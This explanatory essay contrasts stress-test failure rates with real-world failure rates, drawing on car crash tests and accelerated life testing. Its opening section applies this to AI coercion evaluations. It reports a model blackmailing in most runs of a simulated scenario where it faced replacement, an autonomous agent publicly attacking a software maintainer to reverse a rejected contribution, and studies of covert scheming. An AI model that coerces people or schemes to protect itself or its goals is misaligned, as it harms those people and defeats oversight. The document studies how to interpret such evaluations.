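# Stress tests and field failure rates in safety engineering, and what they imply for AI coercion evaluations

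## What does a stress-test failure rate leave out?

In safety engineering, a stress test subjects a product to conditions harsher than normal use. Engineers crash cars into barriers and bake circuit boards to see whether and how they fail. To estimate how often the product will fail in normal use, they combine the test results with data on how often customers meet such conditions. AI companies run comparable tests on their models. In a coercion evaluation, for example, researchers place a model in a simulated situation and check whether it will threaten, blackmail or otherwise pressure people to achieve a goal.

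Readers easily mistake stress-test failure rates for descriptions of AI in everyday use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of one simulated scenario, in which a company was about to replace the model. Fortune's headline, which begins *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), went on to mention the threat to the models. The AI Pulse's newsletter headline, *AI Resorts to Blackmail 96% of the Time*, left it out. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) mentioned that the blackmail came from a stress test, but discussed it alongside a real break-in by OpenAI models and opened with AI "escaping test environments to hack companies or blackmail people".

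Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, by its own models or anyone else's, and did not expect the scenarios to be common. The figure is also dated. Claude 4 was the company's newest model family at the time, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

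### The exposure identity

The 96% is a conditional failure rate, the share of trials that fail under specified conditions, such as one blackmail scenario. A car's crash rating is also conditional, since it describes what happens to the occupants in a given collision. Someone deciding whether to buy the car or install the AI system would rather know the field failure rate, which is the number of failures per unit of real use, such as deaths per million registered vehicle-years. The equivalent for an AI system is the deployment rate, such as misbehaviours per 100,000 responses to real users. Calculating the field rate from the conditional rate requires knowing the exposure, which is how often the product or AI system meets those conditions in real use.

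One formula connects the three:

field failure rate = Σₛ P(s) × P(failure given s)

Here s is one set of conditions, P(s) is the exposure to it, meaning the share of all units of use in which it occurs, and P(failure given s) is the conditional failure rate. The sign Σ means that P(s) × P(failure given s) is added up over every set of conditions. For the sum to be correct, each unit of use must fall under exactly one s, so the list has to include ordinary conditions as well as dangerous ones. The formula is the law of total probability, and it holds for any product. If a product can meet the same condition several times in one unit of use, the average number of encounters replaces P(s), and the sum gives the expected number of failures.

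A stress test measures one factor in one term of this sum. Suppose a scenario makes up a share p of all use and the model fails in 96% of test runs. The scenario then contributes 0.96p to the field failure rate, and the rest of use contributes between zero and 1 − p. If p is one in a million, the field failure rate could be anywhere from about one in a million to nearly 100%. The test result cannot rule out the top of that range, but other evidence about ordinary use usually will.

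A small example shows how far the two kinds of rate can diverge. All its numbers are invented. A company makes garden pumps and counts failures per day of use:

| Condition on a given day | Exposure | Conditional failure rate | Failures per 100,000 pump-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes inside the casing | 1 day in 100,000 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Silt gets into the intake | 1 day in 5 | 1% | 200 |
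| Neither | all other days | 0% | 0 |

Frost looks ninety times as dangerous as silt in the laboratory, but silt breaks about 220 pumps in customers' gardens for every one that frost breaks. Eliminating frost failures would therefore lower the field failure rate by less than 0.5%, whereas halving the failure rate in silt would lower it by almost half.

Now suppose the company starts selling the same pump in a colder country, where the casing freezes on 1 day in 50. The pump and its laboratory result haven't changed, but frost now causes 1,800 failures per 100,000 pump-days, and the field failure rate rises to 2,000, about ten times what it was. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of how the US military tests its equipment, states that reliability always depends on the environment and on how people use the system. A product therefore has no single field failure rate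 that applies to every buyer.

### Per what?

The phrase "96% of the time" doesn't state what the number of failures was divided by. Anthropic used the phrase too, but noted that it had calculated its rates out of 100 samples, where a sample is one run of the scenario. The denominator is therefore the number of trials, which the researchers choose and which doesn't depend on how often similar situations arise in real offices.

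Failure rates from real use also depend on how use is measured. Engineers often give a rate per hour for machines that run for long periods. A pump that fails on average once in 10,000 running hours will fail about every 14 months if it runs continuously, and about every 27 years if it runs for an hour a day. A vehicle-year is one registered vehicle for one year, regardless of mileage, so a type of car that is rarely driven can have a low death rate per vehicle-year and a high one per mile.

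A chatbot's failure rate can conveniently be measured per response, meaning per message from the model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) forecasts misbehaviour by replaying past conversations with a new model, and it uses a rate of 10 in 100,000 messages as an illustration. At that rate, a user has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the behaviour in a conversation with 50 responses, if responses fail independently. A service that sends a billion responses a day would produce 100,000 instances daily. Someone could accurately quote the first figure to reassure the public or the second to alarm it.

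The chance of seeing at least one failure also depends on the number of runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a system that succeeds in 75% of trials and has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Similarly, a model that blackmails in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent runs. A report that a model "blackmailed someone in testing" may therefore rest on a conditional failure rate of 1% or of 96%.

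The two factors in the exposure identity must also use the same unit. One run of a blackmail scenario may contain many responses, so a failure rate measured per run should be multiplied by the number of comparable situations in real use, not by the number of messages.

### Why a high conditional rate can still be news

The exposure identity counts failures without weighing them by severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A high conditional failure rate in rare conditions probably matters little for a garden pump, but a dam that would collapse in 90% of severe earthquakes needs attention even where severe earthquakes come once in a thousand years.

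Exposure can also grow, as it did when the pump went on sale in a colder country. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in the real world, but argued that AI systems are more likely to meet similar ones as people use them more widely and for more purposes. By 2026, Lynch and colleagues could cite a real case of attempted coercion. After a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI system, the system published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that exposure to conditions of this general kind is no longer zero.

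A high conditional rate also shows that a safeguard is unreliable, whatever the exposure. Anthropic concluded from the 2025 test that safety training did not reliably prevent models from blackmailing people, though one could previously have believed that the training would work in any circumstances. One set of conditions in which the training often fails is enough to support Anthropic's conclusion, and the developer can start work on the weakness before those conditions become common.

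### The terms of an AI test

The conditions an AI system faces consist largely of text, rather than the temperatures and amounts of silt that a pump faces. Bengio and colleagues define a language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. Its input is called a prompt. The model normally writes its output piece by piece, with each piece selected partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different results. The conditional failure rate for a fixed prompt can therefore be 30% or 96%, not just 0% or 100%.

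An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending emails or editing files, and see the results before it acts again. Anthropic's guide calls this software a harness and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model may therefore have a different failure rate with different tools.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer or business gives the model before its work begins. It can assign a role ("you handle this company's email") or a goal. A scenario is the whole simulated situation: the invented company, the documents and messages the model can read, the tools it can use, and usually a system prompt. A run is one complete pass of one model through one scenario. It is also called a "trial", "sample" or "rollout".

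Small changes to a scenario can greatly change the conditional failure rate. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want from the system, by varying several parts of their scenarios separately. Scheming rose sharply in every model they tested when they gave the agents an explicit long-term goal. A failure rate reported without its system prompt therefore leaves out part of the condition under which it was measured.

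Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, in what researchers call a reasoning transcript or chain of thought. This transcript is often the best available clue to why a model did something, such as whether it misunderstood the situation or recognised a harm and went ahead. Lynch and colleagues treat such transcripts with caution, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the behaviour.

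### Finding weaknesses and estimating frequency

Engineers run some stress tests to find design flaws and others to assess reliability, and a test designed for one purpose can be useless for the other. The National Research Council describes highly accelerated life testing, a type of qualitative accelerated test in which engineers expose a product to increasing heat, vibration and rapid temperature changes until something fails, so that they can find design flaws early enough to fix them. The council says the results are not meant for assessing reliability, because the tests are short, the stresses are extreme, and many of the failures would be unlikely in normal operation.

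A quantitative accelerated test also raises the stress, but its purpose is to predict how long the product will last in normal use. This requires a physical or statistical model that links time to failure under the raised stress to time to failure under ordinary conditions. The council warns that first guesses at this link may well be wrong, and that trust in the prediction should depend on how well the engineers have validated it.

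OpenAI describes a similar pair of aims in AI testing. Developers want to know how a model responds in situations that are very unlikely in real use. They also want to discover its undesired behaviours and predict how often they will occur after release. OpenAI calls the two goals intertwined, which may be partly why outsiders confuse the results.

Most published stress tests of misbehaving agents are designed to find weaknesses, so researchers deliberately select for failure. Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of its own models. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but the average failure rate over the scenarios kept will be higher than the average over all those tried, because the uneventful ones were dropped. The bias can run the other way for an individual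 model. Lynch and colleagues caution that a low rate may only mean their search missed the version of the set-up most likely to make that model fail.

Testing under ordinary conditions avoids this selection, but it takes many trials to rule out rare failures. If a product gets through n independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 responses would therefore take about 300,000 responses without a failure. OpenAI reports that, in its experiments so far, its forecasting method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on stress tests for rarer ones.

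## How well do crash tests predict deaths on the road?

Car crashes are useful for checking how much a stress test can predict, because laboratories have crashed new models by fixed procedures for decades and a US federal database records every fatal crash on the country's roads. Researchers comparing the two have found that better-rated cars usually protect their drivers better in the kinds of crash that the tests imitate. The ratings are much less useful for predicting how many people will die in a given model each year, because that also depends on who drives it, how, and how far.

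### How a small-overlap test works

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, introduced its driver-side small-overlap front test in 2012. Almost every new car did well in its older moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars were small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The impact often misses the frame rail, so the passenger compartment and other structures have to take most of the energy.

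To reproduce such a crash, technicians place a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and send the car into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, with 25% of the car's width overlapping the barrier. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2016) allows the speed to vary by only 0.6 mph and the overlap by one percentage point. This precision makes cars comparable with one another, but it also limits the test to one of the many kinds of crash that happen on the road. The test's designers also tried other crash configurations. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* reports that one vehicle performed best in all of them, and cites this as confirmation that improvements for one small-overlap test would help in other crashes too.

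After the crash, engineers rate the vehicle on the dummy's sensor readings, the damage to the cabin, and how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) lists 32 sensor measurements, including the acceleration of the head, the compression of the chest and the force along each thigh bone. Cut-off values divide the results into good, acceptable, marginal and poor. The head injury criterion, for example, is a score calculated from the head's acceleration over at most 15 milliseconds. A score of up to 560 is good, up to 700 acceptable, up to 840 marginal, and anything higher poor. The worst result in a body region normally sets that region's grade.

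Each grade below good adds demerits, and the total determines the overall rating: good for 0 to 3 demerits, acceptable for 4 to 9, marginal for 10 to 19, and poor for 20 or more. A poor result for the head or chest adds 20 demerits, so the car is rated poor overall regardless of its other results. A poor result for the lower legs adds only 4, because leg injuries are rarely fatal, so a car with no other faults would still be rated acceptable.

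High dummy readings mean that some people in similar crashes would suffer significant injuries, but IIHS warns that low readings don't rule such injuries out. Drivers differ from the dummy in size and seating position, and a collapsing cabin can injure them even when the readings are low. So the engineers also measure how far ten points of the car's interior have moved, and check high-speed video for problems such as the dummy's head sliding off the airbag.

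### From dummy readings to lives saved

Turning a sensor reading into a probability takes an injury-risk curve, which gives the estimated chance of a particular injury for each value of the reading. Researchers fit these curves to data from laboratory impacts, including tests on cadavers. A common form is the logistic curve:

P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(α − βx))

Here x is the reading, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. US government engineers have used a curve for severe chest injury with α = 4.3425 and β = 0.063, where x is the chest's acceleration in g (multiples of the acceleration due to gravity). It gives a risk of about 14% at 40 g and 36% at 60 g. The risk rises smoothly, so any cut-off between grades involves some judgement. For the thigh and hip, IIHS sets its cut-offs at estimated injury risks of 5%, 15% and 25%.

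The result is a conditional failure rate for one crash set-up. To estimate how many injuries a new design would prevent, engineers need the risk in milder and more violent crashes as well, and the number of people who have each kind. They usually measure a crash's severity by how much the car's speed changes during the impact:

injuries prevented = Σᵥ N(v) × [r_old(v) − r_new(v)]

N(v) is the number of people in crashes with a speed change of v, and r_old(v) and r_new(v) are their risks of injury in the old and new designs. If we use risks of death instead, the sum gives lives saved. We get the sum by applying the exposure identity to each design and subtracting the new design's result from the old one's.

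Federal crash investigations from 1994 to 2015 show that the number of injuries at a given crash severity depends heavily on how common such crashes are. Among belted people in frontal crashes, 7.3% of those whose car changed speed by 35 to 40 mph suffered severe or fatal injuries, compared with 0.64% at 20 to 25 mph. But about 22 times as many people were in the milder crashes, which therefore caused nearly twice as many such injuries. The 35 to 40 mph band contained only 0.33% of the people and 8.6% of the severe or fatal injuries. A design that halved the risk only in that band would prevent about 4% of these injuries overall.

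A single barrier test gives the risk at one crash speed. Engineers have to estimate the risk at other speeds from simulations, further tests or assumptions. Those speeds matter because a stiffer car could be safer in fast crashes and more dangerous in slow ones. Forecasts of benefits can also go out of date. In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) re-examined the 1984 model behind the benefit estimates for compulsory airbags in the US and found that it became invalid when they entered values from 1997. They note that researchers rarely check such estimates after a regulation takes effect.

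### Checking ratings against real deaths

Researchers can avoid much of this modelling by waiting until enough rated cars have crashed and then comparing how often their drivers died. The main difficulty is separating the car's effect from the driver's. Head-on collisions help, because both cars are in essentially the same crash, and reckless driving beforehand has little effect on which driver survives. Kahane (1994) took this approach in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA is the federal agency that runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which crashes cars into a barrier at 35 mph across their full width.

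Kahane found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars matched a model that NHTSA had tested. From the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, Kahane calculated how many deaths to expect in each group of cars. In 125 of the collisions, one model had recorded more than 56 g on the dummy's chest in its test, and the other 56 g or less. In the cars with the higher readings, 80 drivers died, against an expected 68.2. In the cars with the lower readings, 74 died, against an expected 77.6. The reduction in risk for the better cars was therefore

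1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%

The 19% is probably slightly too high, because the 56 g boundary gave the largest reduction in a sample of about that size. But NHTSA's staff tried many ways of separating good scores from poor ones, and all showed a statistically significant relationship, with an overall reduction of about 15–25%. Kahane cautioned that an individual model with a poor score could still be safer than average.

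The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, was more critical of NCAP in *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995). It compared NCAP scores with the death rates of belted drivers in frontal crashes. The worst-scoring fifth of vehicles had significantly higher death rates, but the other four fifths did not differ significantly from one another. GAO also compared NCAP's results with manufacturers' own tests of the same models. The resulting ratings would have differed by one star in 32% of cases and by two or more stars in another 8%. Buyers who paid extra for a fifth star may therefore have been paying for chance variation. Kahane's data also show no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptional scores and cars with average ones.

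A decade later, Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, studied IIHS's moderate-overlap ratings. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles of similar type, the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were 74% lower for the driver of a good vehicle than for the driver of a poor one. The confidence limits were 28% and 91%, so the benefit could have been moderate or very large. Across two-vehicle crashes of rated vehicles more generally, the reduction was 34% and not statistically significant. IIHS announced the research in *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004), where it called the head-on comparison the most relevant and reported the 74% but not the 34%. Head-on crashes resemble the test most closely, but a car buyer could easily have taken the larger figure as the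 benefit in any collision.

The measured difference in death risk is much smaller for the small-overlap test. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and a statistically insignificant 5% for a marginal one. In these data, good and acceptable cars had similar results, and marginal cars were closer to poor ones.

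This 12% is compatible with Farmer's 74%. Farmer's figure comes from a different test and from the crashes most like that test, whereas Teoh and Monfort had to include every kind of frontal crash because federal databases don't identify small-overlap crashes. Suppose small-overlap crashes cause a quarter of frontal-crash deaths, and the rating makes no difference in the rest. A 12% reduction in deaths overall would then require a 48% reduction in deaths from small-overlap crashes. The real figure could be lower, since a stronger cabin probably helps in other frontal crashes too, but IIHS thinks the effect is likely to be much larger in the crashes the test targets. Some of the 12% may come from other safety equipment, which manufacturers were improving during the same years that ratings improved.

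Kahane worked for the agency whose test he was evaluating, and IIHS ran the later studies of its own ratings. Outsiders have found a more mixed picture. David Harless and George Hoffer, economists at Virginia Commonwealth University, studied vehicle lines that NHTSA or IIHS had tested more than once between the 1987 and 2001 model years. Comparing ratings within a line helps control for differences in who drives each line. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports that both organisations' ratings generally matched the death rates of passenger cars but not those of trucks. Trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates, on average, than trucks with the best. Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS results, especially for trucks, because they had few vehicle lines to study. Still, the truck result is a reason not to assume that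 a test validated on one class of product will work on another.

### Deaths per crash and deaths per vehicle-year

Unlike a crash rating, the annual death rate also depends on how often crashes happen:

deaths per vehicle-year = crashes per vehicle-year × deaths per crash

Differences in the number and severity of crashes can easily outweigh differences in protection. Kahane cites figures from the late 1980s in which the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million registered vehicle-years and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. The Corvette is very unlikely to have been nearly nine times as bad at protecting people. Adjusting for drivers' age and sex solves only part of the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet after adjustment for drivers' age and sex and car size, the Nova's death rate was 95% of the predicted level and the Corolla's was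 70%.

The latest figures, in IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), cover deaths from 2021 to 2024 in 2023 models and in earlier versions with the same design. The average was 37 driver deaths per million registered vehicle-years. The Kia Rio, a minicar, had the highest rate at 170, and six models, five SUVs and a pickup, had a rate of 0. IIHS leaves out passengers because every vehicle on the road has a driver, while the number of passengers varies. It separately counts the drivers of other vehicles who die in crashes with each model:

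| Class | Driver deaths per million vehicle-years | Deaths of other vehicles' drivers per million vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| Minicars | 158 | 55 |
| Large cars | 104 | 107 |
| Small cars | 79 | 56 |
| Midsize cars | 67 | 65 |
| Very large pickups | 24 | 110 |
| Midsize luxury SUVs | 17 | 37 |
| All vehicles | 37 | 53 |

Weight explains part of the pattern, but a barrier test captures little of its effect. A car that hits a fixed barrier absorbs only the energy of its own motion, which is lower for a light car than for a heavy one at the same speed. On the road, a light car may hit a heavier vehicle. Suppose a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg pickup, each travelling at 40 mph, collide head-on and stick together. The wreckage will move at about 13 mph in the pickup's direction, so the car's speed changes by about 53 mph and the pickup's by about 27 mph. A 40 mph barrier test would change either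 vehicle's speed by about 40 mph. IIHS therefore recommends comparing ratings only between vehicles of similar size. IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* adds that a small car with a safety award might protect its occupants less well than a bigger vehicle without one.

Weight can't explain why large cars have a higher driver death rate than midsize ones. The large cars include muscle cars, which have powerful engines and a sporty image. Two of these, the Dodge Charger HEMI and the Dodge Challenger, have 127 and 125 driver deaths per million vehicle-years. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says such cars are dangerous mainly because of how people drive them. The institute adjusts its death rates for drivers' age and gender but not for speed or mileage. It suggests that people with several jobs may drive their cheap cars more than richer people drive luxury ones, and that cheap cars may attract more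 inexperienced drivers. Some people may also take more risks in a car that feels safe, which a test with a dummy can't measure.

Vehicles with the same crash ratings can have very different death rates on the road. IIHS gives the two-wheel-drive and four-wheel-drive versions of the Volkswagen Atlas the same crash ratings, and their driver death rates are similar, at 5 and 7 per million vehicle-years. But crashes involving the two-wheel-drive version killed 94 drivers of other vehicles per million vehicle-years, compared with 13 for the four-wheel-drive version. IIHS points to differences in where and how people drive the two kinds of vehicle. Chance probably contributes too, since few deaths involve any one model.

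A recorded rate of zero deaths can also be due to chance. IIHS includes a model if it has at least 100,000 registered vehicle-years or 20 deaths. A model with 100,000 vehicle-years and a true rate of 7 deaths per million vehicle-years would have about a 50% chance of recording no deaths. If it recorded none, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 30 per million, not far below the average for all vehicles. IIHS considers its rates for whole classes more reliable than those for individual models.

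Ratings can also stop distinguishing between products. When the small-overlap test began, about 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By March 2023, virtually all vehicles tested earned a good rating, although some manufacturers may have strengthened their cars mainly where the barrier strikes. Driver death rates among 2023 models still ranged from 0 to 170 per million vehicle-years, and a rating shared by nearly every car can't explain that range.

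A buyer can therefore rely on a crash rating to avoid the worst performers among cars of similar size, but less so to choose between the better ones. Even this took years of data on deaths to establish. Teoh and Monfort published their results 11 years after the small-overlap test began. IIHS calculates the death rate by dividing driver deaths by vehicle registrations, without using its crash tests.

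## How does accelerated life testing turn failures under stress into a field rate?

Manufacturers often need a failure rate before their product goes on sale, so they can't wait years for field data, as researchers did when they checked crash ratings against deaths. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose schedule may allow only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Few would fail in eight months of normal operation, so engineers run a quantitative accelerated test and use the results to calculate how long the components would last in normal use.

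The calculation relies on an acceleration factor, which is the time to failure in normal use divided by the time to failure under the test's stress. If a part lasts 100 hours in the test and the factor is 20, it should last 2,000 hours in use. Engineers can measure the 100 hours directly, but finding the factor requires a model of how the part fails.

### Running the product more often

The model is simplest for products that people use only occasionally. Escobar and Meeker describe a bearing in a washing machine's agitator, the part that churns the clothes. At 8 loads a week, the bearing has a median life of 12 years, or about 5,000 loads. A laboratory that runs 112 loads a week has an acceleration factor of 112/8 = 14 and reaches 5,000 loads in about 10 months. The engineers may have useful results within weeks, because not every bearing has to fail.

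The factor of 14 is correct only if the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. A toaster that didn't cool down between cycles would build up heat and could break after fewer slices than in a kitchen. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints quickly, so a fast test would overestimate their life. Products can also deteriorate when idle. A bearing that rusts between washes has 12 years to do so in a home but only 10 months in the laboratory.

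### Raising the temperature

Engineers can't run a chip more often if it is already on all day, so they raise a stress such as temperature or voltage instead. Heat speeds up many of the chemical changes that eventually make electronics fail. In the late 1800s the chemist Svante Arrhenius found that the rate of a simple reaction depends on temperature roughly as follows:

rate = γ × exp(−Ea/kT)

If a part fails once a certain amount of chemical damage has built up, then doubling the rate halves the time to failure. The acceleration factor is therefore the rate at the test temperature divided by the rate at the use temperature. The constant γ, which depends on the material, cancels out:

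AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

AF is the acceleration factor, and exp[x] means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, measured in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy, Ea, is measured in eV and determines how strongly the reaction responds to heat. In a one-step reaction, Ea is the minimum energy the reaction needs. Most real failures involve several steps, so Escobar and Meeker prefer the term "quasi-activation energy".

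Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C and none of them fails. Customers will use the chips at 55°C. The chip manufacturer Analog Devices uses the same temperatures and test length for its own products, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The acceleration factor is then

AF = exp[(0.7/0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15)] ≈ 78

The test therefore counts as 1,000 × 1,000 × 78 = 78 million chip-hours at 55°C, or about nine years of continuous use for each chip.

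A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, though it can't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were λ failures per hour, the chance of no failures in D chip-hours would be e^(−λD). This chance is 40% when λ = 0.92/D, so 0.92/D is the upper bound at 60% confidence. For 78 million chip-hours, the bound is about 12 failures per billion hours, or roughly one chip in 10,000 failing per year. A 60% confidence level is lenient, because chips with exactly that failure rate would get through the test without a failure 40% of the time. At 90% confidence, which Analog Devices also uses, the bound rises to about 30 per billion hours. At 95% it is 3/D, the same rule as for failures per trial, or about 39 per billion hours.

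The bound also depends on the activation energy, which the company assumed:

| Activation energy (eV) | Acceleration factor | Upper bound at 60% confidence (failures per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 145 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 3 |

The same clean test supports a bound of 41 or of 3, depending on the activation energy, which the test did not measure. To estimate it, engineers need failures at two or more temperatures. Even then, extrapolating to the temperature of normal use magnifies small errors. Suppose that chips appear to last four times as long at 125°C as at 150°C. That implies an activation energy of about 0.8 eV and an acceleration factor of about 150 between 55°C and 125°C. If the true ratio is three instead of four, the factor is only about 53, and the company has overestimated the chips' life in use almost threefold.

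Escobar and Meeker give data from a real test of an electronic device meant for use at 10°C. None of the 30 units at 10°C failed, but 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. Estimates of the device's life at 10°C therefore depend mainly on a line fitted through the three hotter groups.

Other stresses have their own formulas. For voltage, engineers often use a power law, AF = (V_test/V_use)ⁿ, where n is a constant estimated from the data. In a test of generator insulation, n was about 9, so raising the electrical stress from 120 to 170 volts per millimetre shortened the insulation's life by a factor of about 23. If n had been 7 or 11, the factor would have been about 11 or 46. The power law has less theory behind it than the Arrhenius formula, and engineers use it mainly because it has often fitted their data.

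### What justifies the extrapolation

Ralph Evans, a reliability engineer whom Escobar and Meeker cite, argued that a manufacturer can't justify an accelerated test merely by pointing out that it has no other way to get an answer in time. The extrapolation is sound only under these conditions:

- Engineers know the mechanism by which the product fails.
- The same mechanism causes the failures in the test and in normal use.
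- Engineers know how the time to failure changes with stress, all the way from the test level down to the normal level.
- They know the conditions in which customers will use the product.

The failure mechanism is easiest to identify in a simple part. The National Research Council considers accelerated life tests most useful when one type of failure predominates and depends on a single type of stress, so engineers usually test components this way rather than whole systems. A system can fail in many ways, and heat may speed up some of them far more than others.

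High stress can also cause failures that would never happen in use. In a test of insulation for electromagnets, engineers applied five levels of electrical stress, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to predict the insulation's life at 50. The results at the four lower levels lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but those at the highest level did not. Insulation engineers thought that heat had probably built up in a way that didn't matter at lower levels. In a similar study of light-emitting diodes, the hottest group, at 130°C, also failed in a new way. Calculations that included its data gave physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use. In both cases the analysts dropped the highest level. They could recognise the problem only because they had tested at several levels.

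The opposite error is harder to spot. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, warn that extrapolating from these tests can be dangerous, and one reason is that a test can hide the failures that matter most. A masked failure mode is a type of failure that is common in use but rarely appears in the test, because another type destroys the product first. Here is an invented example, using the Arrhenius formula:

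| Type of failure | Activation energy (eV) | Time to failure at 125°C | Time to failure at 55°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 0.9 | 1,000 hours | 31 years |
| Hardened seal | 0.3 | 5,000 hours | 3.7 years |

At 125°C, every device corrodes long before its seal hardens. The engineers measure and extrapolate the corrosion correctly and predict a life of 31 years, but customers' devices fail in under four. Testing more devices at 125°C wouldn't help. At 85°C the seal would fail first, but only after about 18 months, and the company chose a hot test to avoid waiting that long.

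Even with a single type of failure, engineers may choose the wrong formula for how life depends on stress. Escobar and Meeker describe a model of the light-emitting diodes with an extra term for the combined effect of temperature and current. It fitted the high-stress results better than a simpler model, but predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in normal use than in the test. In a study of springs, one version of the formula predicted that 10% of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles, and another predicted 84 million. The data and the engineers' experience with similar materials both favoured the first version, but the data couldn't rule out the second.

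The risk of such errors grows as test conditions move further from normal use. Evans thought acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Industry often wants factors above 10. *Using accelerated tests to predict service life in highly variable environments* (Meeker, Escobar and Chan, 2002) reports that carmakers would like a three-month test that predicts how a coating will hold up over 5 or 10 years, which requires a factor of 20 to 40. The factor in the chip example is higher still, at 78. Evans's limit seems too strict for a failure mechanism that engineers have studied for decades, but it is a sensible warning about a new one.

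### When the use conditions are only partly known

An acceleration factor converts a test result into a failure rate at one chosen use temperature. Customers' chips will run at various temperatures, so the manufacturer still needs exposure data. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip ages about 8 times as fast at 85°C as at 55°C. If it spends a tenth of its time at 85°C and the rest at 55°C, it ages 0.9 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 times as fast as the manufacturer assumed. (Reweighting a deliberately skewed sample corrects for how often each condition occurs, whereas an acceleration factor corrects for how harsh the condition is.)

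Manufacturers often don't know how customers use their products, but they do have records of products returned under warranty. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2008), in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, use these records to fit a model that relates an existing product's laboratory results to its failures in the field. They then apply the model to the laboratory results of a new product that customers will use in the same environment.

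In a simplified example with invented numbers, an old appliance typically lasts 2,000 cycles in the laboratory and 5 years in customers' homes, which suggests that customers run it about 400 times a year. If its successor lasts 3,000 cycles in the laboratory, it should last about 7.5 years in the same homes. The full method has to allow for differences between customers, since an appliance used twice a day will wear out long before one used once a week. It can also handle products that fail in more than one way, as Meeker and colleagues demonstrate on a new design with two types of failure.

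The prediction holds only if the new product's customers resemble the old one's. If the company starts selling to laundrettes, the figure of 400 cycles a year no longer applies. The method also needs a similar earlier product that has been on sale long enough for some units to fail.

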